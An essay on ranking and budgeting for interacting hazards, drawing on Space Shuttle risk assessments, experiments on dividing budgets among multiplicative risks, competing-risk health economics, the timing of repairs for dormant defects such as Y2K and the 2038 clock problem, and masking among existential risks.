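As NASA reduced the foam hazard, other dangers came to rank above it. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, compares a version of the model that NASA presented in 2006 with a revised one. The table below shows some of the leading causes.

| Cause of loss | Earlier rank and risk | Later rank and risk |
|---|---|---|
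| Meteoroids and orbital debris | 2nd, 1 in 320 | 1st, 1 in 277 |
| Explosive failure of a main engine | 3rd, 1 in 670 | 2nd, 1 in 652 |
| Debris during ascent, including foam | 1st, 1 in 250 | 3rd, 1 in 840 |
| Failure of the electrical power system in orbit | 12th, 1 in 5,510 | 6th, 1 in 5,510 |
| Broken shaft seal in a booster power unit | 8th, 1 in 3,150 | 7th, 1 in 5,890 |

The risk from ascent debris dropped by about 70%. Half of the reduction came from changes that kept more foam on the tank, and half from new ways to inspect and repair the heat shield in orbit or rescue the crew. Orbital debris became the largest risk, even though the risk it posed changed little. New findings about how easily an impact could damage the wing's leading edge would have roughly doubled that risk, but the same inspections, repairs and rescue plans offset most of the increase, so they reduced two of the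 three largest risks.

A National Academies report notes that the 1995 PRA left out orbital debris. Managers who relied only on that assessment would therefore have seen a ranking dominated by other dangers. By 1996, however, the programme manager had set a planning limit of 1 in 200 for a critical impact, a risk that would make debris the greatest single threat on some missions. *Debris is Shuttle's Biggest Threat* describes the 2003 assessment as the first to include debris, which accounted for about half of the risk.

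Lower in the ranking, a change of rank could mean little. The electrical failure rose six places without becoming more likely, and it still made up only 1.6% of the total risk. The broken shaft seal rose one place although its risk had almost halved. Some of the causes that had ranked above them dropped because of the new repair and rescue options, and others dropped because analysts had corrected the data or the model.

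Software errors show the same effect over a longer period. Between the first flight and STS-133, their risk dropped from 1 in 600 to 1 in 4,400, but they rose from seventh to sixth in the ranking. They made up about 2% of the total risk both times. Their rank rose only because NASA had reduced some of the larger risks even more.

By 2009, the Shuttle was close to retirement, and Hamlin and colleagues thought NASA was unlikely to make design changes in time to reduce the largest remaining risks. They pointed instead to operational improvements, such as adding a digital camera to the heat-shield inspections. About 40% of the remaining risk came from problems that the crew might be able to correct in orbit if somebody found them before re-entry.

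## Dividing a fixed budget among hazards

A ranking identifies the most important hazard, but someone with a limited budget must also decide how much to spend on that hazard and whether to spend anything on the others. Elga and colleagues solved this problem for independent terminal hazards, then tested how well people solve it by intuition.

In the model, a decision-maker divides a budget T among several hazards. The budget is too small to eliminate any of them. Hazard i has a baseline survival probability sᵢ, the chance of surviving it without further spending, and an addressability aᵢ, the amount by which each unit of money raises that chance. Spending vᵢ on the hazard raises the chance of surviving it to sᵢ + aᵢvᵢ. The decision-maker wants to maximise the product of these chances.

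Money should go first to the hazard with the lowest ratio of baseline survival to addressability, cᵢ = sᵢ ÷ aᵢ. A small sum x raises the chance of surviving hazard i by aᵢx, a proportional increase of aᵢx ÷ sᵢ, or x ÷ cᵢ. Overall survival is the product of the chances of surviving each hazard, so it rises by the same proportion. The ratio is low when the hazard is cheap to reduce or the present chance of surviving it is poor.

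Each unit spent on a hazard raises its ratio by one. The best strategy is to spend on the hazard with the lowest ratio until it draws level with the next lowest, then to spend equally on both until they reach the third, and so on until the money runs out. This gives the formula

vᵢ = T ÷ k + (c̄ − cᵢ),

where k is the number of hazards that get money and c̄ is the average baseline ratio of those k hazards. To find k, the decision-maker lists the hazards from the lowest ratio to the highest and takes the largest k for which the formula gives the kth hazard a positive amount. Each funded hazard gets an equal share of the budget, plus or minus an adjustment for how far its ratio is from the average.

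### A worked example

Suppose the budget is 1 and there are three hazards.

| | Hazard A | Hazard B | Hazard C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline survival | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Addressability | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Ratio | 1 | 1.25 | 8 |
| Best spending | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Survival after spending | 0.325 | 0.65 | 0.8 |

The first 0.25 goes to A, which brings its ratio up to B's. A and B then share the remaining 0.75 equally. C gets nothing, because its ratio is far above the level this budget can reach.

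| Plan | Chance of surviving all three hazards |
|---|---|
| Spend nothing | 8.0% |
| Split the money evenly | 14.1% |
| Spend everything on B, the most addressable hazard | 14.4% |
| Spend everything on A | 16.0% |
| Use the best split | 16.9% |

A gets more money than B because A's survival probability starts much lower, even though the same sum would raise B's by twice as many points.

A hazard's ratio does not depend on any other hazard, so an untreatable background risk affects how much to spend on the other hazards in total, but not how to divide it. If nobody could reduce a fourth hazard that left only a 1% chance of survival, the best split among A, B and C would be the same. But the whole budget would then raise overall survival from 0.08% to 0.17%, so the decision-maker might prefer to spend the money on something else.

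The baseline survival probabilities must come from underlying risks, not observed ones. In the rocket fleet, the chance of surviving ascent is 10% and the chance of surviving re-entry is 50%. Suppose the whole budget could raise the first by 10 percentage points or the second by 40. The ratios of baseline survival to possible gain are again 1 and 1.25, so the best split is 0.625 for the engine and 0.375 for the shield, and 10.6 rockets in 100 would return instead of 5. An engineer who used the shield's observed risk of 5% would enter a survival probability of 95%, get a ratio of about 2.4 and spend everything on the engine, and 10 rockets in 100 would return. The mistake loses only about 0.6 rockets per 100 in this case because the best split already gives most of the budget to the engine.

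### How people divided an imaginary budget

In November 2023, Elga and colleagues recruited 1,199 Americans through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. They asked each participant to imagine running an organisation that works to reduce existential risk, with $100 million to divide among three possible disasters. For each disaster, participants saw its probability and how much the full budget would reduce it. They had to minimise the chance that any of the disasters happened and explain their decisions in writing.

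The researchers registered the study in advance. They prepared 120 versions of the task and gave each participant six, choosing the numbers so that the best answers covered a wide range of splits. The analysis includes the 783 people who finished the tasks and passed a test question hidden among them.

Participants spread the money too evenly. Elga and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 when one disaster gets everything and about 1.10 when all three get equal shares. The average entropy was 1.03 for participants and 0.83 for the best allocations. Some of the difference may come from averaging people's answers, since the researchers describe the bias as one in mean allocations. If half the participants gave everything to one disaster and half gave everything to another, the average would be an even split between the two, which nobody had chosen.

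Participants also paid too little attention to baseline survival. To measure this, the researchers fitted a formula to participants' allocations. In the formula, a disaster gets more money if its addressability is high compared with the others', and less if its baseline survival is high, with a separate weight for each factor. The researchers fitted the same formula to the best allocations to see what the weights should have been.

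| | Weight on baseline survival | Weight on addressability | Correlation with best allocations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best allocations | 3.63 | 2.98 | |
| First study | 0.97 | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Second study, survival wording | 0.34 | 2.94 | 0.52 |
| Second study, survival wording with multipliers | 0.40 | 3.31 | 0.52 |

In the first study, participants gave addressability about 80% of the weight it deserved, but baseline survival only about 25%. With those weights, the formula predicts that a typical participant in the worked example would put 32% of the money on hazard A, 52% on B and 15% on C. Overall survival would be 15.3%, which is better than an even split and achieves about four-fifths of the possible gain.

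The errors do not seem to come from people misreading the task and trying to maximise the sum of the survival probabilities. If they had done so, they would have put the whole budget on the most addressable disaster, and Elga and colleagues found that people's choices did not match this.

Another possibility is that the arithmetic was too hard. In January 2024, the researchers reworded the same 120 tasks and gave them to new participants. One group, of whom 797 passed the test question, saw the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance that it would happen. They also saw what the chance of avoiding it would become if the whole budget went towards preventing it. Another group, of whom 492 passed, saw the same information plus the number by which spending the whole budget on a disaster would multiply the chance of avoiding it. In the worked example, the multipliers are 2 for A,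 1.8 for B and 1.125 for C, so a participant could rank the hazards correctly just by comparing these numbers.

Neither version helped. About 59% of the people who saw multipliers failed the test question, compared with about a third in the other groups, and those who passed still divided the money poorly. The researchers also report t-tests that found no difference between the three groups' average allocations, but these tests could not have found one, because three shares of a budget always average one third. The correlations are more informative and suggest that the new wording, if anything, made the choices worse.

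Elga and colleagues analysed the choices of 2,072 people across the two studies. They conclude that it may be a mistake to present projects one by one with the risk reduction each offers per dollar. Comparing prices per ounce works well for groceries, but the same kind of comparison works badly when the benefits multiply. The researchers suggest showing decision-makers several complete spending plans, each labelled with its effect on the total risk. In the worked example, this would make the choice easy, because 16.9% is clearly better than 14.4%. The researchers did not test this proposal, and analysts would still have to find a good plan to put on the list.

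### Small risks and uneven returns

The stated risks in these experiments were far higher than most real ones. The researchers drew survival probabilities at random from 1% to 99%, and addressability could not exceed the difference between the survival probability and 100%. As Grilo's objection to Elga implies, ignoring baseline survival does little damage when every survival probability is close to 1.

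Splitting the money too evenly can still forfeit a substantial part of the possible gain when risks are small. Suppose the chances of surviving three hazards are 99%, 98% and 97%, and the whole budget could raise them by 0.5, 0.4 or 0.1 percentage points. The ratios of survival chance to possible increase are 198, 245 and 970, so the whole budget should go to the first hazard, which has the lowest ratio. An even split would achieve only about two-thirds of the possible gain.

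This result depends on linear returns, meaning that the last dollar does as much good as the first. Elga and colleagues acknowledge that returns usually diminish. The general rule is to divide the money so that one more dollar spent on any funded hazard would raise the probability of surviving it by the same proportion. If the first few tests or inspections find most of the faults, this rule leads to a more even split. A habit of spreading money around may therefore serve people better in ordinary life than it did in the experiment, where the instructions stated the returns exactly.

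Some projects do no good until they are complete. Spending half the price of a new heat shield, for example, may produce drawings but no protection. A manager with such projects should list the combinations that can be completed within the budget and calculate overall survival for each. The model covers a single decision, so it does not determine the order in which to start the projects.

The participants also had little reason to work hard at the answer, because they received $3 however well they divided the imaginary money. They also had no professional experience of such decisions. The researchers want to repeat the experiments with policymakers before making stronger recommendations.

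### When other people pay for the remaining protection

In the model, one person controls the whole budget, but in public health a government or charity often pays for protection against one disease while families decide what to spend on the rest. Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999), in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*, argue that a programme against one disease can lead families to do more about other diseases.

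Delaying one cause of death lengthens a person's life only if nothing else kills them first. Suppose a man knows that malaria would kill him at 40 and heart disease at 60. Protecting his heart would gain him nothing, because he would already have died of malaria. If a free programme delays his death from malaria until 70, each year by which he delays heart disease adds a year to his life, up to age 70. On this reasoning, people who know their future causes of death would try to delay all of them together, and help with one would give them a reason to work on the others.

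The argument applies the product rule to a family's decision. Suppose a child has an 80% chance of surviving malaria and a 70% chance of surviving all other diseases, so the overall chance of survival is 56%. The parents could pay for treatment that raises the 70% to 75%, but they will do so only if it adds at least 4.5 percentage points to the child's overall chance of survival. It would add only 4 points (80% of 5), so they don't buy it. If a malaria programme then raises the 80% to 95%, the same treatment would add 4.75 points, and the parents would pay for it.

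The child's overall survival rises from 56% to 71.25%, a gain of 15.25 points. An evaluator who assumed that the risk from other diseases had not changed would credit the programme with only 10.5 points and miss almost a third of the gain. *Health investment complementarities under competing risks* (Dow, Philipson and colleagues, 1997), an earlier version of the work, identifies this assumption as the reason evaluations underestimate such programmes.

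Counting only the deaths that a programme prevents from its own disease can also exaggerate its benefit, because some of the people it saves will die of something else, as Bernoulli calculated for smallpox. The treatment adds 4.75 points of survival, but parents give up something they value at 4.5 points, so counting both would add only 0.25 points to the programme's value. The undervaluation is therefore much larger for someone who counts only lives than for someone who also counts what families give up.

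*Death, Tetanus, and Aerobics*, by Dow, Holmes and colleagues, uses data from the Expanded Programme on Immunization, an international vaccination programme, on vaccination against neonatal tetanus, which kills newborn babies. A tetanus vaccine should have no direct effect on unrelated dangers to a baby. If those dangers also decline, one explanation is that mothers take better care of a pregnancy when the baby is more likely to survive.

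Birth outcomes improved after vaccination campaigns in sub-Saharan Africa. But Rossi and Villar (2020), in *Private Health Investments under Competing Risks*, call this evidence "only suggestive", because the campaigns may have included other services that improved mothers' health directly. Mwabu (2008), in *The Production of Child Health in Kenya*, found a strong association between a mother's tetanus vaccination and a higher birth weight, but a woman who goes to a clinic for a vaccine may also get other care there, or may be more careful about her health in general.

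### Malaria nets and family spending in Senegal

Rossi and Villar tested the argument with data on what families spent. Senegal distributed more than six million insecticide-treated bed nets between 2008 and 2010, and held its first nationwide campaign in June 2009. Pregnant women and mothers of young children paid at most €1 for a net that had cost €10 to €12. In 2010, malaria treatment became free in public clinics.

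A national survey asked households about their health spending in 2006–2007 and surveyed them again in 2011. Each household in the study consisted of a mother and her dependent children, and 1,594 of these households appeared in both rounds. Before the campaign, fewer than 40% of parents reported spending anything on their children's health in the previous year.

The campaign covered the whole country, so Rossi and Villar had no untreated region to use as a comparison. They instead compared areas where malaria had been common with areas where it had been rare, so that cheap nets could make little difference there. They split the areas at the national average for 2000, when 24% of children carried the parasite.

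| | High-malaria areas | Low-malaria areas |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly health spending per child before the campaign | 1,720 CFA francs (€2.60) | 7,335 CFA francs (€11.20) |
| Yearly health spending per child afterwards | 5,215 CFA francs (€7.90) | No significant change |
| Change in share of households spending nothing | −17.7 points | −4.7 points |

Spending per child tripled where malaria had been common. The share of households that spent nothing fell by 13 percentage points more there than elsewhere. When the researchers followed the same mothers over time, the difference was about 9 points. In that comparison, the rise in average spending remained statistically significant only when they excluded the highest 1% of spenders.

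More spending on children's health could still mean more spending on malaria. To check this, Rossi and Villar used separate surveys from 2005 and 2010–2011 that asked whether children with diarrhoea had been taken for treatment. In 2005, parents in high-malaria areas were less likely to seek help for a child with diarrhoea, but by the later survey the difference had almost disappeared. The estimate implies that the share of untreated cases fell by about six percentage points more in areas with a 37% malaria infection rate than in areas with a 9% rate, which were the averages for the two groups. This result is significant only at the 10% level in the main model, although Kenya and Rwanda show a similar pattern.

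Several other explanations fit the data poorly. Neither incomes nor access to clinics improved more in the high-malaria areas. Health spending on adults, who are much less likely to die of malaria, did not rise more there either. A campaign that supplied zinc tablets for diarrhoea began in a low-malaria region, so it would have weakened the result.

The size of the response is harder to explain by masking. Malaria caused about 17% of deaths among African children under five in 2000. If 15% of children died before that age, malaria killed roughly 2.6% of all children. Under the product rule, removing that risk would raise the value of protection against other diseases by only about 2.6%. Even if malaria had been three times as deadly in the worst areas, the increase would be about 8%. Spending tripled, but a change this small could affect only families who were already close to paying for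 treatment.

Parents' beliefs may account for some of the difference. Surveys found that African parents saw malaria as the main threat to their children, so they may have thought that the campaign removed a much larger risk. Rossi and Villar note that the information campaigns may also have given parents more confidence in treatment, which would encourage them to treat diarrhoea whether or not malaria had masked it. Savings on malaria drugs may have helped some families, but not households that had spent nothing on them. The study's evidence that protection against one disease can lead families to act on others is therefore stronger than its evidence for why they do so.

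HIV is a closer match for masking because adults in some African regions faced large risks from other causes. Rossi and Villar cite the economist Emily Oster's finding that people reduced risky sexual behaviour more in response to HIV where fewer people died of other causes. Avoiding a disease that kills years later is worth more to someone who otherwise expects to live that long.

### When protection against one hazard replaces protection against another

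Chang (2002), in *A Theory of Health Investment under Competing Mortality Risks*, accepts that the argument about dying only once works when people know exactly when each disease would kill them. The argument does not carry over directly to uncertain lifetimes. In the earlier example with hazard rates of 10% and 2% a year, removing the smaller hazard raised average survival from 8.3 years to 10. Protection against the smaller hazard is therefore worth something from the start, and people have no reason to equalise the expected times at which different causes would kill them.

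Chang also shows that cutting a cause's hazard rate by 1% raises life expectancy by about 1% multiplied by that cause's share of the total hazard rate. If there are two causes, with rates of 10% and 2%, the gains are about 0.83% and 0.17%. In a country with many diseases and no dominant one, a programme against one disease would at first have little effect on life expectancy, so it would give families little new reason to protect themselves against the others.

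Whether they do more also depends on what else they could do with the money. In Chang's model, a person divides wealth between preventive care and everything else that makes life pleasant. Protection against one disease makes protection against another more productive, because the person is more likely to live long enough to benefit. But buying more of both leaves less money for everything else, that money has to last for a longer life, and each extra year may be worth less than the one before. Chang proves that buying more of any kind of preventive care leads the person to buy more of the others if the gain in productivity outweighs these other effects; otherwise, some kinds may replace others.

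Chang illustrates the condition with constant hazard rates and a standard measure of risk aversion, α. In the example, α is between 0 and 1, and it is higher for people for whom extra money loses its value faster. The condition holds if moving 1% of the money left for living expenses into prevention would lengthen expected life by at least about 2.4%, which Chang considers quite feasible. However, people who already spend the best amount on prevention have already taken the most rewarding opportunities. If Chang's equation for that best amount is substituted into the condition, it holds only when α is below one half.

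A higher α does not always prevent the spillover, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In Chang's example, each hazard rate is inversely proportional to the amount of preventive care a person buys against it, so the person spends a fixed share of wealth on prevention. If two kinds of care are equally important and equally expensive, and a subsidy then cuts the price of one by three-quarters, the person will spend part of the savings on the other and buy a third more of it, whatever the value of α.

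One measure is more likely to replace another when both protect against the same hazard, like a main pump and its backup. Rossi and Villar mention a study of the Philippines in which households became less careful about sanitation after they got piped water. Clean water and good sanitation both prevent intestinal disease, so having one made the other seem less necessary.

The estimate for each spending plan should include such responses. In the worked example, the best split gave a 16.9% chance of surviving all three hazards. If money spent on A led families to protect themselves better against C, raising the chance of surviving it from 80% to 85%, the same plan would give 18.0%. If families instead relaxed their own precautions against A, cancelling half of the improvement in the chance of surviving it, the plan would give 13.7%, and the decision-maker would do better to spend everything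 on B.

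## When to start work on a hazard that is still dormant

The best split of a budget does not specify when to start each repair. Timing matters most for a dormant hazard, a masked hazard that does no harm until the pressing one is gone. Spending on it now makes nobody safer yet, but its low rank alone does not mean the work can wait. If work starts late, the hazard can be active and unrepaired for a time, as it was during the four years when the rocket fleet flew with good engines and bad shields.

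When to start work on a masked hazard therefore depends on how soon the pressing hazard will be gone, how long the masked one will take to fix, and how dangerous it would be to leave it unfixed after the pressing hazard is gone.

Suppose a pressing hazard threatens a project at a constant rate of 10% a year, and engineers need five years to fix it. A masked hazard then becomes active at a constant 5% a year and takes eight years to fix. The chance of surviving each period is again e^(−rate × years), and the chance of surviving both is the product of the two.

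| Plan | Years at 10% | Years at 5% | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start on the masked hazard after fixing the pressing one | 5 | 8 | e^(−0.50 − 0.40) = 41% |
| Start on both now | 5 | 3 | e^(−0.50 − 0.15) = 52% |
| Fix the pressing hazard a year sooner, then start on the masked one | 4 | 8 | e^(−0.40 − 0.40) = 45% |
| Fix the pressing hazard a year sooner and start on both now | 4 | 4 | e^(−0.40 − 0.20) = 55% |

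Starting early shortens the gap from eight years to three. To gain as much just by working faster, the engineers would have to fix the pressing hazard in two and a half years instead of five.

Fixing the pressing hazard sooner also wakes the masked one sooner. If work on both has begun, each year saved replaces a year at 10% with a year at 5%. The saving would be worth nothing if the masked hazard also had a rate of 10%, and above that rate it would do harm. (Some writers on existential risk make a similar point about the order in which new technologies arrive.)

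To avoid a gap, work on the masked hazard has to start early enough to finish by the time the pressing hazard is gone. Here the pressing hazard will be gone in five years and the masked one takes eight years to fix, so the work should have begun three years ago. Each further year of delay removes about 5% of the remaining chance of survival.

### When waiting is right

Changing one number at a time shows how much the answer depends on the details.

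| Change to the example | Start after the first repair | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 52% |
| The masked hazard takes 3 years to fix | 52% | 61% |
| The masked hazard's rate is 0.5% a year | 58% | 60% |
| The pressing hazard takes 20 years to fix | 9% | 14% |
| Early work has an 80% chance of being useless | 41% | 43% |
| The owner retires the project after 7 years | 55% | 55% |

If the masked hazard takes three years to fix, the manager can wait two years and still get the full 61%. If the pressing hazard takes 20 years to fix, she can wait 12 years without losing any safety. There is a 70% chance the project will be gone by then, in which case she will never pay for the repair.

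Even in the original example, the pressing hazard has a 39% chance of ending the project within five years. If the manager must pay for the whole repair when it begins, starting now raises the project's chance of survival by about 11.5 percentage points but wastes the money in those 39% of cases. Waiting is better only if the repair costs more than about 29% of what the project is worth. If the repair would cost half as much in five years, that threshold drops to about 17%.

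Later work may also be better informed. Toby Ord made this argument about existential risk in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He calls the problem nearsightedness, because it is harder to see what would help when a danger is further away. Someone who starts early may spend ten years on the wrong risk, or on a problem that others would have solved anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done now could have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

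He made an exception for work that is useful whatever form the danger takes, such as training people, raising money and checking that the effort is going in the right direction. He also made one for work whose stages must be done in order, as in building a skyscraper, though he was least sure how much this mattered. The examples he knew from business suggested a lead of a couple of years at most. In the example above, the eight-year repair needs an early start only if a larger team could not finish it in three years.

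Uncertainty about when the pressing hazard will disappear favours starting work on the dormant one earlier. Suppose both repairs are expected to take five years. If they start together and go to plan, the dormant hazard will be repaired by the time the pressing one is gone. But if the pressing hazard is equally likely to take two years or eight, there is a 50% chance that the dormant hazard will be active for three years before its repair is finished. If the pressing hazard takes eight years, the dormant one will be repaired three years early, but this does not offset the risk of the gap.

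Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that fewer people will have worked on a danger that arrives early, so each extra unit of work on it probably does more good. He compared preparing for advanced AI within 20 years with preparing for it 20 to 70 years away, using the medians of rough estimates from colleagues. They put the early scenario at 0.22 times as likely as the later one, present work at 1.5 times as relevant to it, and total work on the later problem at ten times as much. If the chance of success rises with the logarithm of total work, the value of one more unit is inversely proportional to that total. Extra work on the early scenario was then worth 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about three times as much as extra work on the later one.

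In a second model, where present work attracts more work later, preparing for the later scenario was about one and a half times as valuable as preparing for the early one. Each median is based on only five to eight estimates, so the models are useful for illustrating the opposing effects but are weak evidence about which is larger. For a masked hazard, the early scenario is that somebody fixes the pressing hazard sooner than expected.

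The clearest reason to wait is that the project may be retired before the repair is finished. An eight-year repair is not worth starting if the project will end after seven years. But owners often keep things longer than they intended. If there is an even chance that retirement is delayed past year 13, starting early again raises the chance of survival by almost six percentage points.

### What delay is worth when the facts are uncertain

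Economists deciding whether to act now or wait to learn more weigh two irreversible losses. Money spent on a repair can't be recovered if the repair proves unnecessary, and damage done while waiting may be permanent. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives an example in which a society can pay $2 billion to stop emitting 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton that remains in the environment does $20 of damage a year. In ten years, the annual damage per ton will change to either $10 or $30, with equal probability, and then stay there.

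Pindyck assumes a discount rate of 4% and that 2% of the pollutant decays each year. At the expected damage of $20, stopping now is worth $2.5 billion and costs $2 billion, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if the society waits ten years, it can avoid paying unless the damage turns out to be high. Waiting saves an expected $1.330 billion and adds $1.243 billion of expected damage, so it is better by $87 million.

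That narrow result is easy to reverse. If only 1% of the pollutant decays each year, the damage from waiting lasts longer, and acting now is better by $162 million. If the future damage is instead either zero or $40 a ton, with the same average, waiting is better by $506 million.

The wider spread of possible damage makes waiting more valuable because the society would have more reason to regret spending its $2 billion if the damage fell to zero. A worse bad outcome does not make waiting more valuable, since a society that had acted at once would already have the protection. Waiting to work on a masked hazard is therefore valuable to the extent that good news is possible, for example that the defect is harmless or that repairing the pressing hazard will also fix it. A terminal loss, like a pollutant that never decays, is a reason to act sooner.

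Pindyck's policy takes effect as soon as society adopts it, but many repairs take years. According to *Implementation lag and the investment decision* (Sarkar and Zhang, 2013), the conventional result for business investment is that longer delays and greater uncertainty both make investors demand more before they commit. Sarkar and Zhang find the opposite if the investor can recover enough of the money or if the project's returns grow fast enough.

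*Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) finds that uncertainty discourages investment when the delay between starting a project and completing it is short. When the delay is long enough, some uncertainty encourages investment and only a larger amount discourages it. In *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, the best plan under uncertainty is the same as under certainty if the delay is long enough and the discount rate is zero. These models concern profits, not disasters, but similar reasoning plausibly applies to dormant hazards, because someone who waits for clear evidence still has to do the whole repair after the evidence arrives.

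A manager can often avoid the choice by splitting the repair into stages. Suppose design and testing take the first five of the eight years and account for a tenth of the cost. If she starts only that stage now, she can decide about manufacture in year five, when she knows whether the project has survived. The project's chance of surviving is still 52%, but she risks only a tenth of the money before she finds out. On the earlier assumptions, this is better than waiting unless the whole repair costs nearly three times what the project is worth.

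### Two-digit dates

In the early decades of business computing, memory was expensive, so programmers stored years as two digits. A program that read "00" as 1900 could go wrong when it handled dates in 2000. Chris Barton explains in the New Zealand Herald that programmers expected the old computers to be gone by 2000 and four-digit years to be standard. Instead, the habit spread from mainframes to personal computers and to chips in appliances.

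Their expectation was reasonable for a single program. If owners replace a tenth of their programs each year, about 8% of those written in 1975 will still be running in 2000, compared with about 61% of those written in 1995. Programmers who kept using two digits were relying on replacement dates that moved closer to 2000 with each new program.

The Y2K defect became a problem for some users well before 2000. Umbelino (2026) notes in *Forward to the Past* that the computer scientist Bob Bemer identified it in 1958, and that brokers began major repairs in the 1980s because they had to handle bonds maturing after 2000. By 1987 the New York Stock Exchange had spent more than $20 million on it. Governments took much longer. The economist John Quiggin writes in *The Y2K scare* (2004) that by the time politicians took notice in the late 1990s, it was too late for a cheap, complete repair.

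Repairing the Y2K bug cost an estimated A$12 billion in Australia and as much as US$500 billion worldwide. Almost nothing serious failed on 1 January 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the spending prevented a disaster. Quiggin thinks organisations wasted most of the money. He argues that, outside a few critical systems, they should have fixed faults as they appeared, as they did with other software errors.

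Quiggin's best evidence comes from countries that did little about the Y2K bug. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and worked only on critical systems, yet Italy had no significant trouble. Eastern Europe largely ignored the bug. The market research company IDC estimated that exaggerating the danger cost US$70 billion worldwide. But Barton reports that Basil Logan, the head of New Zealand's readiness commission, rejected this reasoning because IDC had looked at countries such as Russia and Vietnam, which depended less on technology. Quiggin replies that this was hardly true of Italy. He adds that less advanced countries should have suffered more if old software was the main danger.

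Programmers who did the repairs remember it differently. In a comment on Quiggin's *Y2K*, a post written 25 years after the event, one describes finding faults that would have affected laboratories serving millions of patients in Queensland. Quiggin accepts that critical systems needed repair. The two sides disagree mainly about the other repairs, and nobody has done the evaluation that might settle the question. Italy did repair its critical systems, so its experience supports limiting repairs to those systems, not skipping repairs altogether.

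Another commenter, who began programming in the late 1980s, recalls that developers already knew of the defect but kept it even in new programs and major overhauls. Using four-digit years then would have cost little. Failing to do so was a mistake whether the danger was large or small, though the debate over the spending of 1998 and 1999 can obscure this.

### The clock that runs out in 2038

Many computers count time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970 and store it as a signed 32-bit integer, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. The count will reach that limit at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. One second later, an affected system will read the date as 13 December 1901. Storing the count in 64 bits solves the problem for about 292 billion years, but programmers have to change operating systems, libraries and file formats as well as individual programs.

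Many devices will fail for other reasons before the year 2038 problem can affect them. Budde, in *Year 2038*, sees little point in making today's phones survive 2038 because they will have broken down by then, but he expects some cars and building systems to last. Engadget's *Your new tech is still stuck in the year 1970* suggests there is enough time for workarounds, which is fair for equipment that people update or replace every few years.

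Work has to start earlier on long-lived devices. If a device lasts 20 years and nobody can update it, the manufacturer needed to correct the design by 2018. Each uncorrected device sold since then will need early replacement or will still have the defect in 2038. Corbet (2017) warned that some embedded systems then being installed would still be in use in 2038.

Umbelino, of the security company Bitsight, has tried to count affected systems that are visible on the internet. Of about 200,000 public time servers that provided enough information to check, almost 60% ran old 32-bit operating systems. He also found about 500,000 devices running Boa, a small web server for routers and cameras that nobody has officially maintained since 2005 and that almost always runs on 32-bit systems. These counts are imperfect because a 32-bit processor can handle 64-bit time with suitable software, and they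 leave out everything that is not online. Bitsight is developing tools to find vulnerable systems.

When work must start depends on how many devices are vulnerable. For example, Umbelino estimates that replacing 50,000 fuel-tank gauges would cost $1 billion to $1.8 billion and take three to six years, most likely four or five, because the work needs permits and specialist technicians. Even if it took six years, the work could start as late as the beginning of 2032. But at the most likely pace, technicians could replace only about 120,000 gauges in the roughly eleven years that remain. The United States alone has about 192,000 regulated fuel-storage facilities, and nobody knows how many have a vulnerable gauge. A survey is therefore worth doing now, even if the replacements can wait.

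According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Bug de l'an 2038*, many scattered faults are more credible than a simultaneous worldwide failure. Some have already appeared in industrial products that use security certificates expiring after January 2038. The article also describes a Linux file-system format that cannot store later dates and that its developers are replacing with a newer one.

### What should reopen a ranking

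A manager who decides to wait should write down the latest safe start date and the assumptions behind it. The date needs revising if engineers expect to fix the pressing hazard sooner, if the dormant hazard proves slower to repair, or if the owner postpones retiring the product. Copying the defective part into a new product should also prompt a review, because the new product will last longer than the old one.

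Work should start earlier if there is any sign that the hazard can strike before the expected date. SecurityWeek's *The Y2K38 Bug Is a Vulnerability, Not Just a Date Problem* reports that attackers can trigger the 2038 fault today by feeding a device a false time, such as with fake GPS signals. Dover Fueling Solutions confirmed that its tank gauges were vulnerable and released updates. The latest safe start date has already passed for devices whose clocks outsiders can change, though an isolated device of the same model may still have years.

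Reassuring evidence should also prompt a review of a ranking. The consultancy Gartner expected 35% of failures from two-digit dates to occur during 1999, as organisations began to handle dates in 2000. Quiggin points out that nobody reported a critical failure in 1999, even though some poorly prepared organisations had already entered their 2000 financial year. He concluded that the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was also zero. Five or six could still have occurred in 2000 without contradicting the 1999 evidence, and repairs already under way may have prevented others. Even so, the evidence was strong enough to justify reconsidering the most expensive work on ordinary systems.

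Few people had a reason to reconsider it. An official who argued for waiting would have taken the blame for any failure, while one who overspent could say the repairs had prevented trouble. Quiggin suggests giving someone the formal job of arguing against the prevailing view, as the Catholic Church once did when considering candidates for sainthood, but he doubts that this alone would have prevented the overspending.

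## Existential risks that another catastrophe would forestall

An existential catastrophe would kill everyone or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. If AI had already wiped out humanity, an engineered pandemic could not harm anyone, so one existential risk can mask another.

Suppose a pandemic has a 5% chance of ending humanity this century, independently of AI. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% should expect a complete defence against such pandemics to raise the chance of survival by 4.5 percentage points (5 × 0.9), while someone who puts it at 80% should expect a gain of only 1 point (5 × 0.2). Now suppose the same money could instead cut the risk from AI by two points. On either view this would raise the chance of survival by 1.9 points (2 × 0.95), so the first person should rank the pandemic defence above the work on AI and the second should rank it below, even though they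 agree about how dangerous pandemics are.

### How large the estimates are

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad collects older estimates of the total risk. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Participants at an Oxford conference in 2008 gave a median of 19% for human extinction by then. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that civilisation had a 50% chance of collapsing by 2100, though a collapse need not kill everyone.

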